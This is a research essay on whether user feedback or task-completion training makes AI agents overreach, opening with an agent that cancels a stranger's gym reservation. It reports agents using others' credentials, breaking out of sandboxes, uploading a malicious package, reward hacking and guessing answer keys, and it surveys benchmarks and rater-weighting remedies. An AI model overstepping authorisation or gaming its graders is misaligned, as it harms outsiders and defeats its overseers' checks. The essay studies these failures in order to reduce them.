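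With such a system, Bird's agent could have learned from his request to undo the cancellation. It could also have learned from the gym software's confirmation that the cancellation had gone through, which might look like a success. The stranger's reaction would affect the training only if it reached the agent, perhaps as an angry email to Bird. And if each agent learns from its own user's replies, other users' replies can't balance a preference for jumping queues.

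*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a potentially useful safeguard in a reward based on senior software engineers' replies to a coding assistant at their company. For each reply, a judge records whether the engineer was pleased and, separately, whether the engineer's verdict was fair. If the assistant followed its instructions correctly and the engineer still objected, the judge marks the reply as negative but unreasonable.

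The label in this example protects the assistant from unfair criticism, but a developer could use the same kind of label to mark undeserved praise, such as when the user was happy but the agent had cancelled someone else's reservation. The judge would have to see the agent's actions as well as the user's reply, and it could still miss harm that doesn't appear in the agent's record.

### What feedback loops have not yet tested

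The developers each had some other source of information that could have represented an outsider, but they didn't design it for boundary crossing.

| Case | User signal | What else could have counted an outsider's loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs ratings and choices between responses | Other reward signals, safety tests and staff review |
| Meta | Hearts | A safety reward trained on expert annotators' judgements |
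| Cursor | Edits kept and users' replies | Cursor's own tests before each release |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated ratings from 1 to 10 | The veto model |

Models trained on user feedback seem to learn the details of how the signal works, including its gaps, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict. After training, Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions because goodbyes attracted hearts, while Cursor's agent asked more because asking a question avoided a penalty. The two kinds of question had different purposes, but neither change is much evidence of how many questions users wanted.

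Problems caused by training on user feedback didn't reliably correct themselves either. OpenAI had to overrule its own successful user test, Meta's researchers counted goodbyes, and Cursor tracked the rate of edits. Each found the problem by looking at something other than the score they were trying to raise. For boundary crossings, the equivalent would be to count unauthorised actions in the agent's record, whether or not the user was happy.

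Most of this evidence also covers a short period. Meta published a comparison of three versions, and the simulated users never permanently stopped using the product. Cursor's rapid releases are the best real example of a repeated feedback loop, but Jackson and colleagues don't report who stopped using the tool or whether the remaining users wanted a bolder agent. The idea that careful users leave and enthusiasts end up providing most of the ratings is therefore untested here.

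A developer could test for boundary crossing fairly easily on Aikido's mock gym site, which already has a blocked task and a synthetic stranger whom the agent can displace. The developer could run the agent there before and after a round of training on user feedback and count how often it cancels the stranger's place. The test would not require ratings from real users or take a place from a real person. About 290 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% of runs to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level.

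## Does overreach come from user feedback or from training on task completion?

Agents can learn to overreach from training that involves no user feedback. Developers train them on large numbers of tasks that can be checked automatically, and an agent may pass a check by getting past a restriction when it would have failed by stopping. This training probably explains more of the overreach measured so far than user feedback does, although nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question. The two explanations also overlap, because companies can use people's preferences to decide which version of a model to release.

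### How an automatic check could teach overreach

Training on task completion works much like RLHF, except that an automatic test, rather than a reward model, scores each attempt. One common method has the agent attempt the same task many times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task whose intended solution is broken, and two pass because the agent used a login it had no permission to use. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. Training then reinforces the two passing attempts with a weight of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and gives each of the other 14 a weight of −0.125, which discourages them. Some of those 14 may have correctly reported that the task was impossible, but training discourages them just as much as the careless failures.

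An automatic check may well penalize a cautious agent more than users do. In the earlier invented example of blocked tasks, users approved of the cautious agent 30% of the time and the boundary-crossing agent 72.5%. A test that only checked whether the task was finished would give the cautious agent 0 and the other agent 0.9, because its crossings worked in 90% of cases. Averaging users' ratings into that reward would narrow the gap. So user feedback could favour overreach and still reduce it, if the rest of an agent's training favours it more strongly.

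Crossing a boundary increases an agent's reward only if it helps the agent pass a task it couldn't complete properly, so the danger comes mainly from training tasks that are flawed, impossible or too hard. Developers can add tasks with a legitimate obstacle and reward the agent only for accepting failure. If a share m of blocked tasks work this way and the agent can't tell which they are, crossing earns 0.9(1 − m) on average and stopping earns m. Stopping has the higher average reward only when m is more than 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. An agent that can recognise these tasks may learn to behave well only on them, so there is good reason to vary them.

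### What developers blame

In its July announcement of the K3 model, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation and attributes it to training that emphasized long, challenging tasks (Kimi, 2026). When K3 encounters a small problem or an unclear request, it may make decisions the user didn't expect. Moonshot knows how it trained K3, so its opinion deserves some weight, but the announcement doesn't compare K3 with a version trained differently.

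Anthropic has published a much more detailed investigation, a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the exercise and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise.

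Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of overreach. It suspects that a related behaviour, trying to break out of a restricted computing environment, is driven mainly by reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). Its best evidence is a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation, this variant attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. The variant differed in its training tasks rather than in anyone's ratings, so rewards for task completion can evidently produce an agent that attacks outsiders. The experiment doesn't show that such rewards caused the real incidents.

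Anthropic also searched its training records and found mixed evidence. Some simulated computer tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and models responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts' passwords. In one case Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. But Mythos 5 used the simulated setting to excuse this sort of conduct in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and it did so less often as training went on.

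A milder behaviour was more common. In roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models, the model recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then broke it. Mythos 5's most frequent excuse, in 42% of its flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check. We would expect an agent to learn this from automatic marking. However, the behaviour did not become more common over training in any of the five models, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it.

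The other accounts offer less evidence about causes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around limits on a web tool and reaching data that required a token or a fee. No customer was involved, but earlier user ratings could still have shaped the model. According to Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5.6 describes cases where the model "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". In one, a user asked the model only to keep a job alive, and it copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job. User feedback or training on task completion could explain this, because a running job would please an impatient user and also pass an automatic test.

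### Choosing which version to release

Mythos 5 is also the best-documented case of the two causes working together. Anthropic trained two versions. The first version's training included some early tasks with legitimate obstacles that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable. Anthropic concluded that users would probably prefer it too, and released it as Mythos 5.

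Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. It had worried that the tasks made the model lazy, but later experiments gave little support for this. In one, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midpoint with a wider range of alignment tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The new branch averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 at the midpoint. The released model had therefore also improved after the midpoint, which fits poorly with the idea that ordinary training on tasks makes agents steadily more reckless.

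Automatic rewards shaped both candidates, and employees, not customers, then chose between them. The employees were judging usability, so they may never have seen the model cross a boundary, and may have just liked being asked fewer questions. But the more usable version was also the more reckless one. Anthropic's penalty for questions resembles the correction Cursor made when its coding agent began asking questions to avoid risky edits.

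A developer could overrule a preference like this based on its own tests, but only if those tests cover the problem. Mythos 5 passed its pre-release review partly because Anthropic had never tested it on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

### Models that work for the grader

Training might also teach a model to do whatever earns a high score, which is more general than learning any particular trick. This is hard to detect because the behaviour that earns a high score is usually also what the user wants. Mythos 5's training records contain some signs of it. In one episode Anthropic describes, the model settled on 7 as the correct answer but gave 6, because it thought 6 was probably the answer in the key. Guessing at the answer key accounted for 15.5% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning. Anthropic also says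 its research has shown that this kind of reward-seeking, learned from flawed training tasks, can generalise to serious misalignment.

A reward-seeking model would overreach when it expected to be graded on finished work and behave carefully when it expected someone to inspect its conduct. The grader could be an automatic test or a reward model trained on users' ratings, so reward-seeking doesn't favour either explanation. A developer could therefore remove user feedback from training and still have an agent that cuts corners to score well on whatever replaced it.

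### How often agents overreach

Measured rates of overreach range from near zero to near 100% because each team chose its own temptations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and variations on them. In one, the user allowed an agent to consult a forum, and the agent also posted the user's sensitive code there. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each partway through, and had another model play the user and steer the work towards a chosen temptation. They did this with three temptations and three models.

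| Measurement | Number of runs | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, ordinary coding tasks | About 7,500 | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the model and framework |
| Zhang and colleagues, everyday and professional tasks | 6,864 | 19.2% overall, and 10.5% to 26.6% by configuration |
| Lim and Neo, continued coding sessions | 900 | 1% to 94%, depending on the model and temptation |
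| Anthropic, tasks that required probing or breaking out of a restricted environment | Not stated | 0% to 70%, depending on the model |

In about seven in ten of Lim and Neo's runs, the agent got the lowest possible score for overeagerness. The 94% comes from a test in which the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. Agents nearly always found a way to change the file or work around it, but their average score on that test was below 2 out of 10. Anthropic measured what agents do when a task is impossible to complete within the rules. Opus 4.6, the model behind Andrew Bird's gym agent, tried to break out in 56% of runs, while the much newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

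Real sessions are a better guide to ordinary use. An analysis of 8,600 sessions, some public and some from the researchers' own work, found severe cases of an agent weakening oversight without permission in 1.9% of the public ones. In one case, an agent added its code to a project's main version without authorisation. A language model judged the sessions, and the figure excludes other kinds of overreach, but it suggests that serious overreach is uncommon in everyday coding.

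Several of these results are hard to explain if agents overreach only when they need to. All the tasks used by Qu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues could be solved within the user's limits. Agents finished 92% of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, and 19.1% of the finished runs included an unauthorised action. A habit learned on blocked tasks could carry over to tasks where it gains the agent nothing. But across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, those that completed more tasks did not overreach more. This counts slightly against the idea that overreach comes from training on task completion, though most combinations completed about 95% of tasks, so a pattern would have been hard to detect.

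More reasoning also barely reduced overreach, which occurred in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Aikido's researchers had expected extra reasoning to make the gym agent refuse more often, but this result makes that less likely.

### Stating the limits, or asking about them

Telling an agent what it is authorised to do can greatly reduce overreach. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request stated the authorised scope. Removing that statement raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios at random, so the larger figures probably describe cases that are unusually sensitive to wording.

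Agents usually follow a rule once someone states it. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models applied written permission policies with at least 97% accuracy. Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file test with an explicit rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped overreaching completely, while K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. This partly supports Moonshot's advice to give K3 explicit limits. It also suggests that most overreach comes from how agents fill gaps in their instructions, since an agent that had learned to defy restrictions in general would have ignored the explicit rule too.

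The software around the model may matter as much as its training. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of Qu and colleagues' runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. Across the three models they compared in every framework, the overreach rate in OpenHands ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%. This didn't seem to reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. A developer who removed those pauses because users found them annoying could raise the rate of overreach without retraining the model.

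Zhang and colleagues did not find the same advantage. OpenHands was one of their three frameworks, and average overreach rates in all three fell between 18.1% and 19.7%. Agents in every framework could contact the user, which may have removed most of the difference. Rates varied more with whether agents used that option. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for the model, framework, effort and subject area, but it could still reflect something else about the runs in which agents chose to ask.

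Agents also ask the user less often than their own judgements would suggest. Pochampally had ten models judge whether an agent should take a proposed action, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out. All ten asked the user less often when acting, and one dropped from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so training may not explain the drop. But we would expect a drop like this if models had learned to give careful answers about permission and, separately, to finish tasks.

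### Tests that could separate the causes

The two explanations make different predictions about when agents overreach.

| What to compare | If completion training is the cause | If user feedback is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the user and harm to an outsider | Similar rates, unless the automatic test checks for one of them | More overreach when an outsider pays |
| Crossings the user will see and crossings the user won't | Similar rates | More overreach when the user won't see it, if users dislike it |
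| Work a computer can mark and work only a person can judge | More overreach in work a computer can mark | Overreach in both |
| The same model before and after training on users' ratings | Overreach is already there before | Overreach rises afterwards |

The most informative comparison is between overreach that harms the user and overreach that harms someone else, because users have a reason to penalize harm to themselves that automatic tests lack. Two of Lim and Neo's tests approximate this comparison. In one, the agent's own login failed and a nearby file contained a named colleague's working login, which agents used in only 1% to 6% of sessions. In the other, agents got around a locked file in the user's own project in 87% to 94% of sessions. These results appear to contradict the user-feedback explanation, which predicts that agents would override the user's restrictions less often than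 they would misuse someone else's identity.

The comparison has serious problems, though. In many sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login, so it couldn't have misused it. If it found the login in only ten sessions out of 100 and used it in six, it would have misused the login in 60% of the sessions where it had the chance. The locked file was impossible to miss, and an agent could reasonably mistake the lock for a fault that needed fixing. Using a named person's account is also more obviously wrong than changing a file's settings.

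In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened a code submission from a colleague's account. The simulated user objected on the colleague's behalf, complaining that this would notify her team and attribute the work to her. The agent then used her account again to close the submission. Another model wrote the complaint, so it isn't evidence of what real users would say, but training on complaints like this would discourage overreach.

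Other benchmarks provide only indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action caused direct harm. They found overreach in 17.9% of runs with harm and 20.8% without, and the difference was not significant. Their categories of harm include both a user's lost money and a stranger's exposed data. Anyone with the released tasks could run a simple first test by sorting the 185 harmful ones by who is harmed and comparing the rates of overreach. Pochampally found that models were about equally willing to act whether or not other people would see the result, but an action can be visible to other people without harming them.

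Pochampally's human annotators provide some evidence that user feedback contributes to overreach. When an instruction no longer asked for the proposed action, the share of trials in which models chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of annotators' votes in favour of acting fell only from 81% to 53%. A model trained on ratings like theirs would learn to do more than users had asked for. There were only three annotators, all computer science students, and they had nothing to gain from the actions. People who did might have been even more lenient.

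A better test would vary only who loses when the agent oversteps. Researchers could give an agent a full booking calendar and a request for a slot that it can free only by cancelling an existing booking. In half the runs, that booking would be another of the user's own, which the user hasn't offered to give up, and in the other half it would be a stranger's. Let d be the rate of overreach when the booking is a stranger's minus the rate when it is the user's. A single measurement of d would reveal little about the effect of feedback, because a model could have picked up respect for strangers' property, or the lack of it, in pretraining. The researchers would need to measure d before and after a round of training on user feedback. If that feedback teaches agents to shift losses onto outsiders, d should rise.

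If overreach rates are around 25%, an experiment would need about 590 runs in each of the four conditions, or roughly 2,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points in d at the 5% significance level. Zhang and colleagues ran about three times as many.

The most direct approach would be to branch a model's training, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A developer could train two copies from the same midpoint, one with automatic rewards alone and the other with users' ratings added, then run both on the booking test. A third copy could be trained with ratings from the people who lost their bookings as well. Large developers already have everything this requires, and academic researchers could try it on a small open model, with paid participants as the users and the people who lose their bookings.

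## Can a better choice of raters correct the bias?

Better sampling and weighting can correct part of the bias. When enthusiasts or satisfied customers supply too many of the ratings, a developer can give those ratings less weight and get close to what users as a whole think. But no weighting can recover the opinion of the stranger on Andrew Bird's waitlist, who never had a chance to give one. To include that opinion, developers would have to find the people their agents harm, put other raters in the same position, or simulate them. Each option is possible but has serious problems.

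### Weighting users' ratings

Pollsters commonly correct an unrepresentative sample by post-stratification. They sort respondents into groups, average the answers within each group, and weight each average by the group's share of the population. In an invented example, enthusiasts are 20% of an agent's users but supply 60% of its ratings. If 80% of the enthusiasts' ratings and 50% of the other ratings are favorable, raw approval is 68%. Weighting the two groups by their share of users lowers the figure to 56%. The corrected figure is accurate only if the users who rate the agent resemble those in their group who don't.

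Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 chatbot models, and used post-stratification to weight the results to match census data. Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, so they have an interest in showing that sampling matters, but a gap of eight places is large enough to take seriously.

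Census weights can make a sample of hobbyists more closely resemble the general public, but each participant still judged only their own conversation, which gave them little evidence about the models' conduct. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner.

Inverse propensity weighting is more useful when satisfaction affects who responds. It weights each rating by the inverse of its propensity, the chance that the person gives a rating. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought the method to recommendation systems. In its example, film fans mostly rate films they like, which makes low ratings so scarce that a system can look accurate while badly misjudging what people dislike.

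For approval ratings, one version of the estimate is

approval = Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

where the sums cover everyone who gave a rating, yᵢ is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and pᵢ is that person's chance of rating. Suppose an agent has 1,000 users, of whom 900 are satisfied and 100 are not. It has also harmed 200 outsiders, who have no way to rate it. All these numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Chance of rating | Ratings received | People each rating stands for | Weighted total |
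|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 900 | 10% | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Dissatisfied users | 100 | 2% | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmed outsiders | 200 | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

Raw approval is 90 out of 92, or 98%. Weighting gives 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, which is the true figure among users. But if all the outsiders disapprove, approval among everyone the agent affected is 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. Weighting can't recover that figure because there are no outsiders' ratings to multiply, and a propensity of zero would mean dividing by zero. Schnabel and colleagues state explicitly that their method assumes every rating has some chance of appearing in the data.

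The 90% estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on responses from only two dissatisfied users. There is about a 13% chance that none of the 100 dissatisfied users would respond, in which case the weighted estimate would be 100%. If four responded instead of two, it would be about 82%. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same weakness, noting that a few large weights can dominate the result when propensities are small.

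Self-selection can also make an agent look worse than it is. If 900 of 1,000 users were satisfied but only 5% of them pressed approve, while 30% of the dissatisfied users complained, there would be 45 approvals and 30 complaints. Raw approval would be 60%, although 90% of users were satisfied. A developer therefore can't assume that ratings are too generous and lower them all.

### Where the weights come from

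The 10% and 2% are given in the example, but a developer wouldn't know them, because nobody has recorded how the silent users feel. Schnabel and colleagues offer two ways to estimate propensities. One is to ask some people to rate items chosen at random, then compare their answers with the ratings that people volunteer. In the example, volunteered approvals equal 9% of all users. If a random sample showed that 90% of users were satisfied, a satisfied user's chance of rating would be 0.09/0.90, or 10%.

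That random sample would already be enough to estimate overall approval. With 400 users, the margin of error would be about three percentage points if they all replied. The weights are useful because they let a developer correct a much larger collection of ratings and train on it. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the weights from a small random sample of song ratings and roughly halved the squared error of their predictions, from 1.89 to 0.99. But *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that unbiased ratings are expensive and therefore scarce.

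The other way is to predict who responds from what the developer knows about them, such as age or how often they use the product. This needs no random sample, but it can leave much of the bias in place if happiness affects how likely otherwise identical users are to respond. A sample of current users also leaves out people who quit, though the developer may still have their email addresses and could include them.

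Weighting is even harder with implicit feedback. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider signals such as copying a chatbot's answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to copy it, so those who don't copy may dislike the answer or may simply not be inclined to copy. The researchers simulated this kind of feedback from three datasets with known true ratings. On one dataset, a reward model trained with plain inverse propensity weighting explained 5.5% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 11.8% for a model with no correction. Weighting helped somewhat on the other two.

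Wang and colleagues' method estimates both the user's preference and the chance that the user copies an answer, and it explained 31% on the same dataset. It might have prevented some of the trouble Meta had when it treated every answer without a heart as a zero. But it assumes that copying an answer means approving of it. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would only recover what the user thought of the answer, so a user who liked the result without noticing that the agent had crossed a boundary would still count as satisfied.

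There is some evidence that choosing raters carefully works better than reweighting everyone who took part. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 people from the PRISM study. The panel matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on only the panel's preferences and another on everyone's preferences, weighted by each person's chance of being selected for such a panel.

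An AI judge then compared the models' answers against 75 principles written by a separate group of Americans. The panel's model beat the model that weighted all raters equally in 61.8% of comparisons, despite training on about a tenth of the data. The reweighted model won only 52.0% of the time. Sana and colleagues drew just one panel, so some of the panel's advantage may be luck, and only 56 of its 145 members came from the American part of the study. The method also requires developers to collect and protect personal details about raters, which few preference datasets include.

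The seven characteristics don't include whether an agent has ever taken something from the person. A representative panel would consist mostly of bystanders. Asking them would be better than asking Bird, because they would not have gained from the cancellation, but it is unknown whether they would object as strongly as the person who lost the place.

### Waiting for the consequences

Developers can also keep the same raters and ask them later. A user who rates an agent immediately is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the agent's own report may influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to avoid this, called hindsight simulation. After a simulated customer takes a shopping chatbot's advice, another model generates the likely outcome, such as whether a television has the promised resolution. The rater sees the outcome before judging the chatbot.

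When Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on immediate ratings instead, satisfaction rose while customers made worse purchases. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions met a customer's requirement. They then had 200 people each try a chatbot trained in one of the two ways and give a rating before and after learning whether the purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
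|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of five | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of five | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled people, which is why the problem is easy to miss.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. The model generates them without reference to what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by being overly positive. Inaccurate outcomes could still train it to give bad advice. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. Much of what agents do has consequences of this kind.

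For boundary crossing, delayed feedback should help most when the user is harmed later. Someone whose agent exposed their passwords might approve at first and be furious a few days later. Delayed feedback would help the stranger much less, because the outcomes in this study were all the user's own. After enjoying his class, Bird might have rated the agent higher.

A developer could extend the simulation to show Bird the stranger arriving at the gym and finding no reservation. Users would then see harm they would otherwise miss, but they would still decide how much it mattered. In the earlier invented example, users who saw a stranger's loss but gave it a tenth of the weight of their own interests still preferred the crossing 67% of the time. If the developer waited for real outcomes instead, many users wouldn't answer a question about something their agent did last month, and the developer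 may have replaced the model by then.

### Finding the people an agent harmed

Weighting works again once outsiders have some chance of responding. If the developer in the earlier example randomly sampled 20 of the 200 harmed outsiders and all 20 disapproved, each would count as ten people. The estimate would be 900 out of 1,200, the true 75%.

But finding even those 20 would be difficult. In the gym case, the agent's record might identify the cancelled reservation, but only the gym would know how to reach the member who made it. The gym would need a lawful reason to share that member's details with an AI company the member may never have heard of. Telling the member what happened could also expose Bird, whose conversation with the agent was private. A developer could ask users in advance for permission to contact people their agents affect, but users with the most to hide might well be the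 ones who refuse.

It is also unclear who should be asked to rate the agent. When the agent removed the person in first place, the two strangers between that person and Bird each moved up. A survey of everyone affected except Bird would have included at least two people who gained and one who lost. If it asked only whether they were happy with their new position, a majority could have said yes. Raters would need to know how the change came about, and the developer would still have to decide how to combine their answers.

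Paid stand-ins, such as study participants who lose a place in a paid session to an agent, avoid most of the privacy problems. They would consent beforehand and be compensated afterwards. The loss would have to be small for ethical reasons, so stand-ins could represent someone who missed a gym class much better than someone whose reputation an agent had attacked. Asking people to imagine the loss would cost less, but Bocian and Wojciszke's work suggests that people judge imagined acts more by norms and less by self-interest, so they might react more calmly than outsiders who had actually lost something.

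### Hiding the rater's role

A rater who doesn't know whether they will be the user or the outsider has a selfish reason to consider both. The philosopher John Rawls called this idea the veil of ignorance and used it to think about fair rules for a society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it on rules for an AI assistant in five studies with 2,508 participants.

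Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees for money, where some positions had far more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off members or maximise the group's total harvest, which meant helping those who already had the most. Some participants knew their position when they chose, and others didn't. In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high among participants who didn't know their position.

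People also tended to stand by that choice. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off later drew a good position, where that rule would cost them money. When asked again, 66% of those who had chosen without knowing their position kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Participants' explanations suggest that they were thinking more about fairness than about avoiding risk.

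To apply this to agents, a developer could show paid raters a transcript of the gym booking and tell them that a coin toss will decide whether they receive Bird's outcome or the stranger's. In the earlier example, the crossing was worth 1 to the user and −3 to the stranger, so a rater who could be either person expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 from it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such raters would prefer the crossing 27% of the time, compared with 73% for users who ignored the stranger.

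Whoever designs the lottery has a lot of power, though. If an agent exposes the records of 1,000 customers to save its user an hour, a coin toss between the user and one customer would greatly understate the harm. A lottery also leaves out any outsiders nobody thought of. And it can't work on ordinary users, because they already know which person they are, as Bird did.

The studies leave two further doubts. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant effect on people's choices in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the two rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B". There might also be no effect when people are given only a bare rating button. Participants were also choosing a general rule for an assistant that served the whole group, and the researchers left open what would happen if one person owned it. Even people who don't know whether they will be the owner may feel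 that an agent should side with whoever pays for it.

### Public panels

A developer can ask members of the public to set rules before any particular user has something to gain. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that both main opinion groups tended to support, rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles on all nine dimensions tested, and was about equally good at language and mathematics.

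This is good evidence that a developer can turn public input into a working model. It is much weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. An agent that must be as helpful as possible and fair to everyone faces such a conflict when a class is full.

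Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because their answers had caused problems in a pilot. That was reasonable for a short online exercise, but it removed some of the people most likely to meet agents only as outsiders. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The requirement for support from both opinion groups partly answers this objection, but people who lose out to agents may be scattered across both groups and too few to block anything.

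Newer panels have considered agents directly. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum of 503 people in India and the United States, held in November 2025 with companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Its guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The second question invites participants to think as customers. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a related survey on what leeway and limits agents should have when acting for users, which is closer to the problem of agents crossing boundaries. Stanford, whose researchers run the forum, said more companies planned to join the 2026 round.

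Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* may be a better model for consulting outsiders. In October 2025, it asked 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss rules for algorithms that make decisions about people. Most people encounter such an algorithm when a company uses it on them, so participants had a natural reason to think about how it affects the people it is used on. A forum on agents could ask, "What may someone else's agent do to you?"

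Panels are slow and expensive, and they produce general rules. A panel could tell a developer that agents must not cancel strangers' reservations, but it would never find out that an agent had cancelled one.

### Complaints and incident reports

With a complaint channel, the person who lost the place could report the cancellation to the developer, but agents would have to identify themselves. If the gym's system had emailed the displaced member that an AI agent had cancelled the reservation, with a reference number and a link for objections, the member could have responded within minutes. Few agents now identify themselves reliably to websites, let alone to the people behind the bookings.

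Incident databases don't fill this gap. The OECD has an entry on the gym case because Bird's story reached the press. The entry lists consumers and businesses as affected and classifies the event as harm to a community, which helps researchers count and compare incidents, but it doesn't record what the displaced member thought.

Complaints would also need careful handling, because weighting magnifies false ones. Suppose 5% of the 200 harmed outsiders complain, so the developer receives ten complaints and counts each as 20 people. If a rival company then submits ten fake complaints, the developer would estimate that 400 outsiders had been harmed, and measured approval would fall from 75% to 64%. Some honest complaints would also be mistaken, such as one from someone who lost the last place in a class to an agent that booked it fairly.

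Checking each complaint against the agent's record would stop most of this. But it would require keeping detailed records of what users' agents did, which many users would dislike, and trusting the developer to judge complaints about its own product. An independent body could judge them instead, but that would cost more. Even then, complaints would come mainly from people who had noticed a loss and cared enough to write in, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that an agent had behaved well.

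### Simulated representatives

An AI model could speak for the outsider in every session, at little cost and without contacting anyone. The closest test so far is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. In the main experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities by personally joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an AI representative that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

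Participants liked direct discussion best, scoring it 7.6 out of ten on average, followed by representatives at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. On more detailed questionnaires, representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion in satisfaction, and 82% in perceived fairness. Most participants thought their representative had described their opinions accurately.

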